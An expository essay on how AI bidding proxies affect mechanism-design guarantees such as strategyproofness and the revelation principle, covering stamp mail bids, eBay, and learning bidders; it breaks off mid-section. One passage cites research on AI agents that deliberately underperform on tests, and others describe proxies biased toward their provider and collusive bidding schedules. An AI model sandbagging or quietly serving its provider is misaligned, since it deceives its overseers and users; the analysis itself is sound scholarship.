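# AI Proxies That Bid and Negotiate for People: What Happens to the Guarantees of Mechanisms

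## Principals, proxies and what a mechanism guarantees

An AI proxy is software that takes part in a market for somebody else. For example, a collector tells an auction site the most she will pay for a stamp, and a program on the site bids for her. Or a shopper asks a chatbot to find a used bicycle and haggle over the price. The principal is the person or firm whose money is at stake, and deals with the market only through the proxy. Two companies are usually involved as well. The provider builds or runs the proxy, and the operator runs the auction, exchange or website where the trade takes place. Sometimes one company is both.

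Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of such markets. Some of its best-known results are guarantees to the participants. Under certain auction rules, for instance, nobody can gain by misstating what an item is worth to them. Economists proved these results for participants who send their own messages, but a participant who uses a proxy instructs the proxy, which then writes the messages to the market.

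### Mechanisms, types and honest reports

Mechanism design theory began with the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1960. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the item and who pays what.

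A participant's type is what she knows and the others do not. In the simplest auctions, the type is a single number, the value v that a bidder puts on the item. This is also her reservation price, the most she would pay (a seller's reservation price is the least he would accept). Her utility is the value of what she gets minus what she pays. If she gets an item worth 100 to her and pays 70, her utility is 30; if she gets nothing and pays nothing, it is 0.

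In a direct mechanism, each participant's only message is a report of their type. The report may be false, and the theory assumes that participants tell the truth only when it benefits them. Let u(v; b, r) be the utility of a participant of type v who reports b while the others report r. Truthful reporting can be optimal in a stronger or a weaker sense.

- A mechanism is strategyproof if u(v; v, r) is at least as large as u(v; b, r) for every v, b and r. Honest reporting is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others do.
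- It is Bayesian incentive compatible if the same inequality holds on average over the others' types, given that the others report honestly.

Economists use the weaker property because it is easier to achieve. The Academy's survey gives the example of a public project such as a bridge. The strategyproof scheme of Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves gets people to state honestly what the bridge is worth to them, but the taxes it collects generally don't add up to the bridge's cost. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget by requiring only that honesty be the best strategy on average.

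### The second-price auction

The standard example of a strategyproof mechanism comes from Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a bidder values the item at 100 and her only rival bids 70. If she bids 100, she wins, pays 70 and gains 30. Now suppose a proxy bids for her and submits a bid other than 100.

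| Bid the proxy sends | Rival's bid | Result | Her utility | Utility from an honest bid of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | wins, pays 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 70 | loses | 0 | 30 |
| 120 | 110 | wins, pays 110 | −10 | 0 |
| 60 | 50 | wins, pays 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 120 | 70 | wins, pays 70 | 30 | 30 |

Her bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays if she does. A wrong bid therefore hurts her only when the rival's bid falls between it and her true value, and her loss is the gap between the rival's bid and her value. If her value is 100, a proxy that always bids 60 does her no harm when the rival bids below 60 or above 100. If she learns only whether she won, she could use the proxy for a long time before noticing the problem.

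In a first-price auction, by contrast, the winner pays her own bid. A bidder who values the item at 100 and bids 100 gains nothing even if she wins, so a sensible bidder bids less. How much less depends on what she expects of the others. Vickrey worked out one case exactly for the descending "Dutch" auction, which is strategically the same as a sealed first-price auction. If there are N bidders whose values are all equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range starting at zero, each should bid (N − 1)/N of her value, which is half when there are two bidders. A proxy that faithfully bids its principal's full value of 100 in such an auction therefore serves her badly.

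The difference between the stronger and weaker guarantee also matters more when bidders use proxies. Take two bidders with values equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a direct mechanism in which the higher report wins and the winner pays half of what she reported. If the rival is honest, a bidder with value v who reports t wins with probability t/100 and then gains v − t/2. Her expected gain is t(v − t/2)/100, which is largest at t = v, so the mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible. But suppose the rival uses a proxy that halves every value it passes on, so that the rival's reports never exceed 50. A bidder with value 100 who reports honestly wins for certain, pays 50 and gains 50. If she reported just over 50, she would still win for certain but would pay about 25 and gain about 75, so honesty is no longer her best strategy. In a second-price auction, an honest bid would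 still be at least as good as any other if the rival used the same faulty proxy, because strategyproofness holds whatever the others report and whatever their reasons.

### From principal to proxy to mechanism

Both guarantees compare the message v with other messages the mechanism might receive instead, without specifying who composes the message.

A principal with type v makes a statement s to her proxy. The proxy turns s into a message b, and the mechanism combines b with everyone else's messages to produce an outcome. Strategyproofness makes b = v the best message to send, but the principal only chooses s. If the proxy passes on s unchanged, she still does best by telling it the truth. If the proxy subtracts 40 from every number, a true value of 100 reaches the mechanism as 60, so she would do better to lie to the proxy and say 140, even though the mechanism itself is still strategyproof.

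This raises three questions that need separate answers: whether the principal is honest with the proxy, whether the proxy serves the principal, and who else sees what the principal told the proxy. The definitions above don't cover the third question, because in them a report affects a participant only through the outcome. In practice, someone also holds the information in the report, and the provider or the operator may use it.

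### Stamp dealers and their mail bids

Proxy bidding is older than computers. Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, traced it in the stamp trade to the 1870s. William P. Brown, a New York dealer, explained in his 1878 catalogue that collectors out of town could send in their highest price, and the auctioneers or a named agent would bid for them as if they were in the room. With two mail bids of 20 and 25 cents, the lot would start at 21 cents and go to the sender of the 25-cent bid unless someone present bid higher. The price an absent winner paid therefore depended on the second-highest bid, some eighty years before Vickrey's paper.

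The trouble was that the auctioneer now knew the bidder's maximum. Suppose a collector sends in a maximum of 100 and the next bid is 70. An auctioneer who invents a rival bid of 99 cuts the collector's gain from 30 to 1. According to Lucking-Reiley, auctioneers selling other people's stamps typically took around 25 percent of the price in fees, so the fake bid would earn them about 7. An auctioneer who owned the stamp would keep the full 29. One former auctioneer, Jeff Purser, admitted that when he had a bank loan due the next day, he charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot. Purser's wife, who ran the business with him, made him redo the invoices. Herbert Trenchard, a long-time collector, bid lower in mail sales because of this sort of risk. He also worried that a very high bid would prompt the auctioneer to take a second look at the lot and withdraw it.

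Trenchard's low bids show how the questions are connected. He bid below his true maximum because the auctioneer would see his bid, even though the auction's rule in theory makes honest bidding the best strategy. The alternative was to hire an independent agent, who kept the maximum from the auctioneer and charged 1 to 5 percent of the purchase price. Because the fee rises with the price, the agent has a slight incentive to overpay, though Lucking-Reiley thought it small compared with the business an untrustworthy agent would lose. This testimony comes from a few people in one trade, so it doesn't establish how common cheating was. But the incentive to cheat exists wherever the operator also holds the bidders' maximum bids.

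### eBay's proxy bidding

eBay turned that arrangement into a mass product. In the late 1990s, it told users that each had "a little magical elf (aka proxy)" that would outbid the other elves up to a limit. eBay's current help page, *Automatic bidding*, describes the same system. The user enters the highest price she is willing to pay, and eBay bids for her in steps, just enough to keep her in the lead. The size of the step depends on the current price. For example, it is $1 between $25 and $99.99, and $2.50 between $100 and $249.99. A user with a limit of $100 against a rival with a limit of $70 should win at about $71, which is the second-price result plus one step.

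The operator and the provider are the same company here. O'Reilly's *Bidding on eBay*, a user's manual, calls the maximum "a secret amount", but eBay has to know it in order to bid for the user. Lucking-Reiley gave some reasons to worry less about cheating here than in the stamp trade. Internet auctioneers took 5 percent or less of the price, they had a reputation to lose with hundreds of thousands of customers, and eBay at that time published the losing bidders' maximum bids and e-mail addresses, so a suspicious winner could check. He had himself entered a maximum of $800 for some used software and paid $550, but he noted that this did not rule out cheating, because the true second bid might have been well under $550.

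### Obedient proxies and many goods

eBay's proxy is optional and handles one item at a time. The economists Ausubel and Milgrom (2002), in *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, put proxies at the centre of an auction for many goods at once, such as radio spectrum licences, where bidders care about combinations. A later chapter, Ausubel and Milgrom's *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, sets out the procedure. Each bidder reports to a proxy what every package is worth to it. The proxy may be a program or even the auctioneer, and its use is compulsory. Bidding then goes in rounds:

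1. Any proxy whose bidder is not a provisional winner makes the new bid that its bidder would like best, according to the reported values, as long as such a bid is still profitable.
2. The auctioneer looks at all bids so far, old and new, and picks the compatible set that brings in the most money, taking at most one bid from each bidder. Those bidders become the provisional winners.
3. When a round brings no new bids, the provisional result becomes final.

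With a single item, this amounts to a second-price auction. With several, the incentive to be honest depends on whether the goods are substitutes. Goods are substitutes for a bidder when a higher price for one never makes the bidder want less of another. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no bidder gains by misreporting while the others are honest. If the rules also let bidders report only values that make the goods substitutes, honesty is best whatever the others report.

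When the goods are not substitutes, the guarantee can fail even if the proxies follow their instructions exactly. One of the chapter's examples has four licences, a wide and a narrow band in each of two regions, East and West. Bidder 1 wants the two narrow bands and values the pair at 10. Bidders 2 and 3 each want the two wide bands, which they value at 20 and 25 respectively. Bidder 4 wants both East licences and bidder 5 wants both West licences, and each values its pair at 10. If everyone reports honestly and bids rise in equal steps, bidder 1's proxy has reached 10 by the time bidders 4 and 5 drop out, so bidder 1 wins the narrow bands but gains nothing. If it had kept its bid at 0, it would still have won, and gained 10, because competition between bidders 2 and 3 would have pushed the price of the wide bands high enough to beat bidders 4 and 5.

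So a bidder may still gain by lying to a perfectly obedient proxy. Ausubel and Milgrom also show that, whatever the others report, the bidder has a best response that subtracts one fixed amount from all of their true values (and reports zero where the result would be negative). The bidder can be truthful about how much better one package is than another and misstate only the overall level.

The chapter also states its main efficiency result only for the preferences that bidders report. Given those preferences, the auction's outcome lies in the core, which means that no group made up of the seller and some bidders could do better by trading among themselves. Showing that the reported preferences resemble the bidders' actual preferences requires a separate argument about incentives.

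### Instructions in ordinary words

By 2015 computer scientists were thinking about markets in which most participants might be programs. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, described AI research as an attempt to build *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, and asked how to design rules for an economy of such agents. They suggested that if AI came close enough to that ideal, economists' theories of rule design might fit artificial agents better than they fit people. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning* quoted a more everyday version of the question: how would norms change if, for every purchase, "I let my software agent talk to your software agent?"

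The proxies that now do this are often language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. They take instructions and reply in ordinary words, and they differ from eBay's elf in ways that matter for all three questions.

eBay's proxy takes one number and applies a rule that anyone can read on the help page, so a user can work out what her proxy will do with any limit she enters. A language model might get "I'd love this, but I don't want to go crazy, maybe a hundred or so". Is that a value of 100, or 110, or 90 with some room to move? The definitions above assume that an honest report exists and that everyone can recognise it. With a sentence, somebody has to decide what number it stands for, and in practice the model decides. It may decide differently on another day or for a slightly different wording. No published rule connects s to b, so the principal can't work out whether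 to say 100 or 140, and a bad bid may come from her vagueness, the model's misreading or a bias that the provider built in.

People who describe what they want in words may also reveal more than a mechanism needs. A second-price auction requires only one number from each bidder, but a shopper explaining to a chatbot what she wants may mention her deadline, her salary and the three auctions for other bicycles she has already lost. Any of these details could help a proxy that works for her, but could also help a seller or a provider work out how much more she would pay.

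Proxies could also help bidders report a value for every package of items. Twenty items make more than a million packages, too many for a person to value by hand. A firm can say in a paragraph that it needs matching licences in neighbouring regions and has little use for one alone, and a language model could turn that paragraph into a value for each package. But the honest report that the theory requires may then not exist until the proxy writes it, and the principal would have no list of her own to check it against.

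## The revelation principle as a theorem about proxies

According to the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism has an equilibrium in which everybody reports their type honestly and the outcome is the same for every combination of types. A designer looking for the best auction can therefore search only among direct mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium. The standard proof gives every participant a proxy.

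Allan Gibbard proved a version of the revelation principle in 1973 for strategies that are best whatever the others do. By the end of the 1970s, Roger Myerson and, separately, Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin had extended it to equilibria in which each strategy is best on average, given what the others do. In 1982 Myerson extended it to participants who also act after reporting, and so must be obedient as well as honest.

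### The proof

Suppose each participant in the original mechanism has an equilibrium strategy s, a rule that gives a message s(v) for every type v. Participants may have different strategies, and the messages need not resemble honest reports.

1. Give each participant a proxy that applies her strategy for her. If she reports type t, the proxy sends s(t).
2. Suppose everyone else is honest with their proxies. The mechanism then receives from them exactly the messages they would have sent in the original equilibrium.
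3. A principal of type v who reports t makes her proxy send s(t). She could have sent that message herself in the original mechanism, and because s was an equilibrium strategy, it would have earned her no more on average than s(v).
4. So she can't gain by lying to the proxy. If everyone is honest, the messages and the outcome are the same as before.

The proxies and the old mechanism together form the new direct mechanism. If s(v) was the best message in the old mechanism whatever the others sent, then telling the proxy the truth is also best whatever the others report. This is Gibbard's version of the revelation principle.

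### A first-price auction with proxies

In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, Vickrey's formula gives an equilibrium in which each bids half of her value. The proxy therefore bids half of the value its principal reports. Together, the proxy and the auction form the direct mechanism from the previous section, in which the bidder with the higher report wins and pays half of her report.

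A bidder with value 80 can report 80 and let the proxy bid less. If the rival reports honestly to the same kind of proxy, the bidder's average gain from reporting t, by the formula from that section, is t(80 − t/2)/100, which is largest at t = 80.

| Report | Proxy's bid | Average gain, rival honest with the same proxy | Gain, rival always bids 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 21 | 24.78 | 59 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
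| 80 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

In the last column, the bidder knows that her rival always bids 20. An honest report still produces a bid of 40, which wins and gains her 40. But if she reports 42, the proxy bids 21, and she gains 59. The proxy still halves the reported value, but halving is no longer a best response to the rival. A proxy that bid 21 for everyone with a value above 21 would make honesty optimal again. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the proxy's rule suits the rivals' bidding.

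### What the construction takes for granted

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, lists four things the construction needs that a designer rarely has: the equilibrium, knowledge of the payoffs and of how likely each combination of types is, a trusted party to run the combined mechanism, and a channel that can carry a full type. Dube argues that AI proxies and the platforms they run on now supply all four, which seems overstated for at least some markets.

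Halving is easy to derive for two bidders with evenly spread values, but most markets have no such formula. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general. Problems in this class always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Even a close approximation can be this hard to find. Exceptions include two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and some auctions in which simple learning programs get close to an equilibrium. Learning is a form of computation, so the same limits apply to the auto-bidder or language model that Dube describes as learning the equilibrium the designer can't compute. Dube later accepts that somebody has to measure how far the proxies are from equilibrium.

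The proxy also has to fit the number of rivals and the spread of their values. Suppose the halving proxy enters an auction with four rivals who each bid four-fifths of their value, which is the equilibrium for five bidders. For a principal with value 80, it bids 40, which beats all four rivals about 6 percent of the time and gains 2.5 on average. A bid of 64 would gain about 6.6, but she would have to report a value of 128 to make the proxy bid that much, and no one's value can be that high. An auto-bidder that takes part in thousands of similar auctions a day can estimate the number of rivals and the spread of their values from its records, while a chatbot buying one used bicycle has much less information.

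*Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies a designer who knows only that the participants' types come from one of several distributions, while the participants know which one. If at least two participants have at least two possible types each, the revelation principle fails for some set of preferences, however the designer weighs the distributions. Honesty may be best for a participant under one distribution but not another, and a direct mechanism that asks only for her type can't always make it best under both. Letting participants report the distribution as well as their type removes this problem.

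A language-model proxy might do better here than the textbook one. The halving proxy accepts only a value, so the bidder has no honest way to use what she knows about her rival. eBay's form has no field for that kind of information either. If she could tell a chatbot that the item is worth 80 to her and that her rival always bids 20, she would have no reason to lie about either, provided the chatbot correctly worked out a bid of 21.

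Better software doesn't remove the need for a trusted party. Dube assumes that the platform runs the mechanism it has published. Stamp auctioneers who took mail bids were trusted in the same way, and some abused that trust. If the operator can use a bidder's honest report of 80 to raise the price, the proof no longer applies, because the bidder is then playing under different rules.

### Reports that cost too much

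The channel has to carry everything about a principal that affects her equilibrium message. For one item, that is a number, but for items she values in combination, it can be a value for every package. Dube's citation for this requirement is Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal's 2006 study of how much participants must communicate for a market to find an efficient allocation.

Computing the report may also take a lot of work. *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, by Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), was an early statement of the problem. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) makes a similar point in a formal model of games in which computation can lower a player's payoff. Its simplest example is a player who gets 1 for doing no computation and 0 otherwise. This player never reports a type, because reporting takes some computation. The example is extreme, but milder versions are common. In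 an ascending auction for a factory site, a firm only has to decide whether the site is worth more than the current price, and it can stop investigating once the price is clearly too high. A direct mechanism requires the exact value at the start, and the firm might have to pay engineers to find it.

A language model can make reporting easier. In Dube's account, the principal supplies "a few honest sentences in place of a full contingent plan". However, the paper's formal results let each principal report any type in full, which a few sentences may not do. Suppose two firms would honestly write the same paragraph about radio licences, though one values the northern region at 10 million and the other at 14 million. A proxy that has only the paragraph sends the same message for both firms, which is wrong for at least one of them if their equilibrium messages differ. The model could ask follow-up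 questions, but then the principal has to work out her values after all.

The last requirement is that the proxy serve its principal. The classical construction doesn't need to assume this separately, because its proxies carry out the principals' own equilibrium strategies. A real proxy may be built to serve other aims. Suppose a provider earns a fee on every completed purchase and sets its proxy to bid three-quarters of the report in the two-bidder auction. If a user with a value of 80 reports it honestly, the proxy bids 60, which always wins but gains her only 20. A report of about 53 would bring the bid back down to 40 and raise her average gain to 32. How much such a user can gain by lying depends on which messages she can get the proxy to send, and the next section measures this gain as within-range regret.

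### Proxies that are only close to equilibrium

The proof also works when the proxies are slightly wrong. Suppose that, whatever her type, no principal could gain more than ε on average by sending a different message while all the other proxies kept to their rules. Then, as Dube shows, no principal can gain more than ε by lying to her own proxy, given that the other principals are honest. As in step 3 above, a lie can only make the proxy send some other message, which gains her at most ε. Setting ε to zero gives the original principle.

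For example, suppose both proxies in the first-price auction bid 60 percent of the report instead of half. A bidder with value 100 who reports honestly bids 60, wins for certain and gains 40. Her best bid would be 50, which wins five times in six and gains about 41.7 on average. The difference is smaller for lower values, so ε, the most anyone can gain by lying, is about 1.7. If finding the best lie takes time and effort worth more than that, it's hardly worth looking for.

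The same result is true but nearly useless against the rival who always bids 20. A bidder with value 100 and a halving proxy gains 50, but a bid just over 20 would have gained almost 80, so ε is about 30. The guarantee weakens as ε grows, and ε depends on everyone's proxies. If one provider updates its model, the users of other providers' proxies may gain a reason to lie even though nothing has changed on their side. A small ε also does not mean that the market produces a good result, since the equilibrium that the proxies approximate may itself be bad.

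### When honesty is not the only equilibrium

The revelation principle guarantees that the new mechanism has an honest equilibrium, but the mechanism may also have others. Even the second-price auction does. Suppose two bidders have values of at most 100, and one always bids 100 while the other always bids 0. The first always wins and pays nothing, and the second could win only by paying 100. Neither can gain by changing her bid, so this is an equilibrium, and the seller earns nothing. Honest bidding is still at least as good as any other bid for both of them, but they have no incentive to switch to it.

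Whitmeyer proved that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if a designer facing such extra equilibria always judges a mechanism by the equilibrium she likes best. It was already known that this attitude was sufficient, but not that it was necessary. If she gives any weight to a worse equilibrium in even one set of possible payoffs, then in some environment a mechanism with extra messages beats every direct one.

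His simplest example has two participants, each equally likely to be type 0 or type 1. In the direct mechanism they report 0 or 1, and each wants to be honest if the other is honest and to lie if the other lies, so honesty and lying are both equilibria. The designer prefers honesty and can eliminate the lying equilibrium by adding a third message, C. The table gives one participant's payoffs.

| Her message | The other is honest | The other lies | The other sends C |
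|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| False report | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −½ | 1 | −½ |

C gives each participant a higher payoff than a false report, whatever the other does, so neither lies. When neither lies, an honest report gives a higher payoff than C, so honest reporting is the only equilibrium. A direct mechanism can't copy this because it has only one report per type. With two types, it needs both reports to give the designer her best outcome, so it has no third report to serve as C.

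So replacing a market's full set of messages with proxies that accept only a type could remove the message that kept everyone honest. Users who believed that everyone else was lying to their proxies might then have good reason to lie too. Whitmeyer proves that this problem arises in some environments, but not that it arises in any particular market. He shows that it can arise even when types are independent and each participant's payoff depends only on her own type and the outcome.

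Money can solve the problem under stricter conditions. Whitmeyer assumes that types are independent, and that the designer knows how likely each type is and can set payments of any size. The designer can then find a direct mechanism that has honest reporting as its only equilibrium and earns her an amount as close as she likes to what she earned before.

The designer adds payments that average out to zero when everyone is honest. Suppose two participants are each equally likely to have a high or a low value. The first receives an extra sum if their reports match and pays it if they differ. The second faces the reverse, with different amounts. As long as each reports "high" half the time, neither can expect to gain or lose from these payments. If the second reports "high" more often, the first gains by also reporting "high", which gives the second a reason to switch to "low", so no uneven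 pattern of reports can be an equilibrium once the payments are large enough. A participant could still swap her two reports and keep the frequencies even. But the other would then face the same mix of reports as under honesty, and the designer has already adjusted the mechanism so that honesty is strictly the best reply to that mix.

This would be hard to use with consumer proxies. The payments average zero but may be large in any one transaction, and someone buying a single bicycle makes only one. They also depend on how often different reports arrive. If another provider's model regularly understated its users' values, the extra payments would no longer average zero for honest users, just as if those users had lied.

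### Reports that someone can partly check

So far, anyone could claim to be any type. In practice, some claims need evidence, so a participant may be able to imitate some types but not others. Economists call this partial verification, and Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied it in 1986. With partial verification, the revelation principle may fail, as a small example shows.

Suppose a marketplace wants to give a badge to suppliers of types B and C but not to type A, and every supplier wants the badge. A's can pass for B's, and B's can pass for C's, but A's can't pass for C's. If the marketplace gives the badge to everyone who claims to be a B, the A's will claim it too. If it gives the badge only to those who claim to be C's, the B's will claim to be C's and get it, but the A's can't. So the marketplace gets the outcome it wants only if the B's lie. According to *Automated Mechanism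 Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), once the revelation principle fails in this setting, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case), even with two outcomes and the same preferences for every type, as in the badge example.

The example depends on a gap in who can imitate whom. If A's could also pass for C's, the trick would fail and honest reporting would do no worse. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, assume no such gaps. They study a designer who faces an AI agent with unknown aims and abilities. A capable agent can deliberately do badly on a test, but a weak one can't fake an ability it lacks. They prove a revelation principle for a single round of reporting and action. Because the agent still chooses what to do after reporting, the mechanism has to deter it from misreporting and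 then disobeying.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian 2026, revised October 2026) extends this to relationships that last several periods. The proof is again a proxy construction. The new mechanism takes the AI agent's reported type, works out what message that type would have sent in the old mechanism, and proceeds as if it had received that message. An AI agent that can pass for another type can also send any message open to that type. Every lie in the new mechanism therefore corresponds to a deviation that was possible but unprofitable in the old one. Tian counts an outcome as attainable if at least one equilibrium produces it, so Whitmeyer's warning about other equilibria applies here too.

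In both papers, the AI agent has the private information and the designer sets its rewards and permissions, so its role differs from that of a user's proxy. The results could help a provider decide how much freedom to give a proxy whose abilities it can only partly test, but they don't show whether a user should be honest with that proxy.

Partial verification could apply to the users as well. An operator might ask buyers for proof of funds. Buyers can't show more money than they have, but they can show less, as when a buyer with 100 in the bank shows only an account containing 60. The check would therefore stop some people from overstating what they can pay, but it wouldn't stop the bidder who tells her proxy 42 instead of 80.

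## When a user gains by misreporting to its own proxy

The proxies in the equilibrium construction follow a fixed rule, such as bidding half of whatever their principal reports. Software that bids in thousands of auctions a day often learns instead, starting with no information about what to bid and shifting towards bids that have done well. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, asked whether a principal should tell a learning proxy what an item is worth to her. They found the reverse of the textbook result. She may gain by lying to the proxy in repeated second-price auctions, but under one condition she doesn't in repeated first-price auctions.

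### How the proxies learn

In their model, two principals each report a value to their own proxy, and the two proxies repeatedly bid against each other for the same kind of item. The principals' values and reports never change, and a proxy never bids more than its principal reported.

A proxy's regret compares what it gained over the whole sequence with what it would have gained by making the best single bid every time, if the rival's bids had stayed the same. Let b_t be the proxy's bid in auction t, r_t the rival's bid, and u(b, r) the utility from bidding b against r. After T auctions,

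regret = max over b of Σ u(b, r_t) − Σ u(b_t, r_t).

Suppose a proxy gained 300 over 1,000 auctions, and the best fixed bid would have gained 320. The proxy's regret is 20, or 0.02 per auction. A proxy is regret-minimising if its regret per auction shrinks to zero as the number of auctions grows. Kolumbus and Nisan cite data from advertising auctions in which bids are largely consistent with regret minimisation.

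A standard algorithm of this kind is multiplicative weights:

1. Give every possible bid the same weight.
2. In each auction, pick a bid at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Afterwards, work out the gain g that each possible bid would have brought against the rival's actual bid, and multiply that bid's weight by e^(ηg). The learning rate η is a small number that sets how fast the weights move.

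Suppose a proxy in a second-price auction has a reported value of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the rival bids 0.3, every bid above 0.3 would have gained 0.2, so the weights of those bids grow by about 2 percent. If the rival bids 0.7, none of the bids available to the proxy would have won, so no weight changes.

### Why the second-price auction fails

Suppose one principal reports 1 and the other 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that with multiplicative weights the proxy with the higher report ends up winning every auction, as one would expect, but pays less than 0.5 on average. In their simulation it paid about 0.27. This happens because the losing proxy stops learning:

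1. At first both proxies bid more or less at random, and each wins some auctions.
2. For the first proxy, any bid above 0.5 always wins at a profit, so its weight moves there quickly. Soon it almost never bids 0.5 or less.
3. From then on, the second proxy can't win with any bid open to it. All of its bids would have gained zero, so their weights stay where they are.
4. Its few early wins favoured higher bids slightly, but not enough to rule out the low ones. It goes on bidding anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and the first proxy pays whatever those bids happen to be.

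A bid of 0.5 is still optimal for the second proxy, but by now every other bid is equally good. The result resembles the equilibrium from the previous section in which one bidder always bids 100 and the other always bids 0.

Suppose a principal whose true value is 0.4 faces a rival who honestly reports 0.5. If she is honest too, her proxy loses and she gains nothing. If she claims a value of 1, her proxy wins every auction after the early ones, even though her rival values the item more. It pays about 0.27 each time, which earns her about 0.13.

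Each auction in the sequence is still strategyproof, so the user can't gain by misreporting if the rival's bid is fixed. But over the sequence, her report changes the rival's bids. When she claims a value of 1, her proxy wins so consistently that the rival's proxy never learns to bid 0.5.

Higher false reports work even better, because the rival's proxy then wins fewer early auctions, its bids stay more evenly spread, and the average price falls towards half of the rival's report, here 0.25. A principal who has the higher value therefore also has a reason to exaggerate. Lying is risky for the principal whose value is 0.4, though, because she has to know something about the rival to gain from it. If the rival bids 0.5 by hand instead of using a learning proxy, she loses 0.1 in every auction by claiming 1. If the rival also exaggerates and reports 0.9, she can expect to pay at least 0.45 for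 something worth 0.4 to her.

### When the losing proxy does learn

Kolumbus and Nisan implicitly assume in their proof that both proxies have the same learning rate. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) show that if the losing proxy learns much faster than the winning one, it learns to bid its principal's true value while the winner is still making low bids, and the price is correct. If it learns at the same rate or more slowly, its bids stay too low however long the auctions go on. When providers choose the learning rates before the values are known and both values come from the same distribution, the losing proxy fails to learn to bid honestly at least half the time. A principal's incentive to lie may therefore depend on a learning rate set in someone else's software.

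The problem also depends on the same bidder winning every time. According to *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020), learning bidders settle on honest bids in second-price auctions if their values change at random from one auction to the next. A bidder who lost the last auction may then have the higher value in the next one, so every proxy keeps meeting rivals it can beat and keeps learning. The problem is therefore most likely where a few bidders with steady values meet repeatedly. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a few large travel websites competing for the same hotel advertisement in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*.

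Where the ranking is stable, the auctioneer can supply the missing randomness. She can occasionally ignore the ranking of the bids, pick one bidder at random and offer that bidder the item at a random price between 0 and 1, selling if the bid is at least that high. A bidder with value 0.5 gains 0.125 on average from such an offer if she bids honestly, but only about 0.094 if she bids 0.25, because she misses the prices in between. The losing proxy can learn from these offers. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that their version of this idea makes a broad class of regret-minimising proxies converge to honest bids at any learning rate, and that a principal's gain from lying to her proxy shrinks to almost nothing in the long run.

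The randomness costs the auctioneer some revenue, because a low bidder sometimes gets the item. If she uses the same rules throughout, her shortfall over T auctions, compared with honest second-price bidding, grows at least in proportion to T^(3/4). If she uses a randomised auction until the proxies have learned and then switches to an ordinary second-price auction, the shortfall grows only about as fast as √T. For a million auctions, ignoring constants, T^(3/4) is roughly 32,000 and √T is 1,000.

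### First-price auctions and their condition

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the winning proxy has a reason to lower its bid. If the users report values of 1 and 0.5, the proxy with the higher report learns to bid only slightly more than the other. The losing proxy can profitably outbid it whenever the winning bid drops much below 0.5, so the losing proxy keeps learning too. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, both proxies end up bidding about 0.5, the price that a second-price auction with honest bids would have produced.

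This makes it best for each principal to report its true value to its proxy. The principal with value 0.4 who claims 1 now pays about 0.5 when it wins, losing about 0.1 each time. In effect, the learning proxies turn a first-price auction into a second-price auction between their principals.

The theorem behind this covers two proxies whose algorithms are regret-minimising and "mean-based", meaning that they rarely choose a bid that has done clearly worse than another so far. Multiplicative weights is one example. If the long-run frequencies of the two proxies' bids settle down, the proxy with the higher report almost always wins and pays close to the lower report. Kolumbus and Nisan don't prove that the frequencies settle, but they conjecture that the result holds for multiplicative weights without this condition.

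Low regret alone doesn't guarantee competitive prices. Suppose both users value the item at 1 and their proxies always make identical bids, bidding 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 in a quarter of the auctions each, with a coin toss deciding the winner. Each proxy gains about 0.271 per auction on average. A proxy that always bid just over 0.73 would gain slightly less than 0.27, and no other fixed bid does better. So neither proxy has any regret, but the average price is about 0.46 instead of 1. Somebody could program proxies to follow this schedule and compete normally only if the other departs from it.

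Deng and colleagues worked out when mean-based proxies reach an equilibrium of the first-price auction. If three or more bidders share the highest value, the proxies always reach one. If two share it, the proxies play an equilibrium in almost every round, though their behaviour may never fully settle. If one bidder has a strictly higher value, the proxies may not reach an equilibrium at all. In the paper's example, with values of 10, 7 and 7, the first proxy bids 7 every time, while the other two cycle through bids of 6 and 1, then 1 and 6, then 1 and 1.

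The example weakens Kolumbus and Nisan's result less than it seems to, because the highest bidder still wins every time and pays 7. The example also uses a simpler algorithm that doesn't guarantee low regret. But a lie that changes who wins usually involves bidders with different values, and no one has yet proved in general that the convergence condition holds for them.

### Two advertising slots

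The first-price result also fails when the auction has more than one prize. Kolumbus and Nisan studied an auction in which two advertisers compete for two slots, and the bottom slot brings half as many clicks as the top one. The higher bidder gets the top slot, and each advertiser pays its own bid per click. Both value a click at 1, so the slots are worth 1.5 in total.

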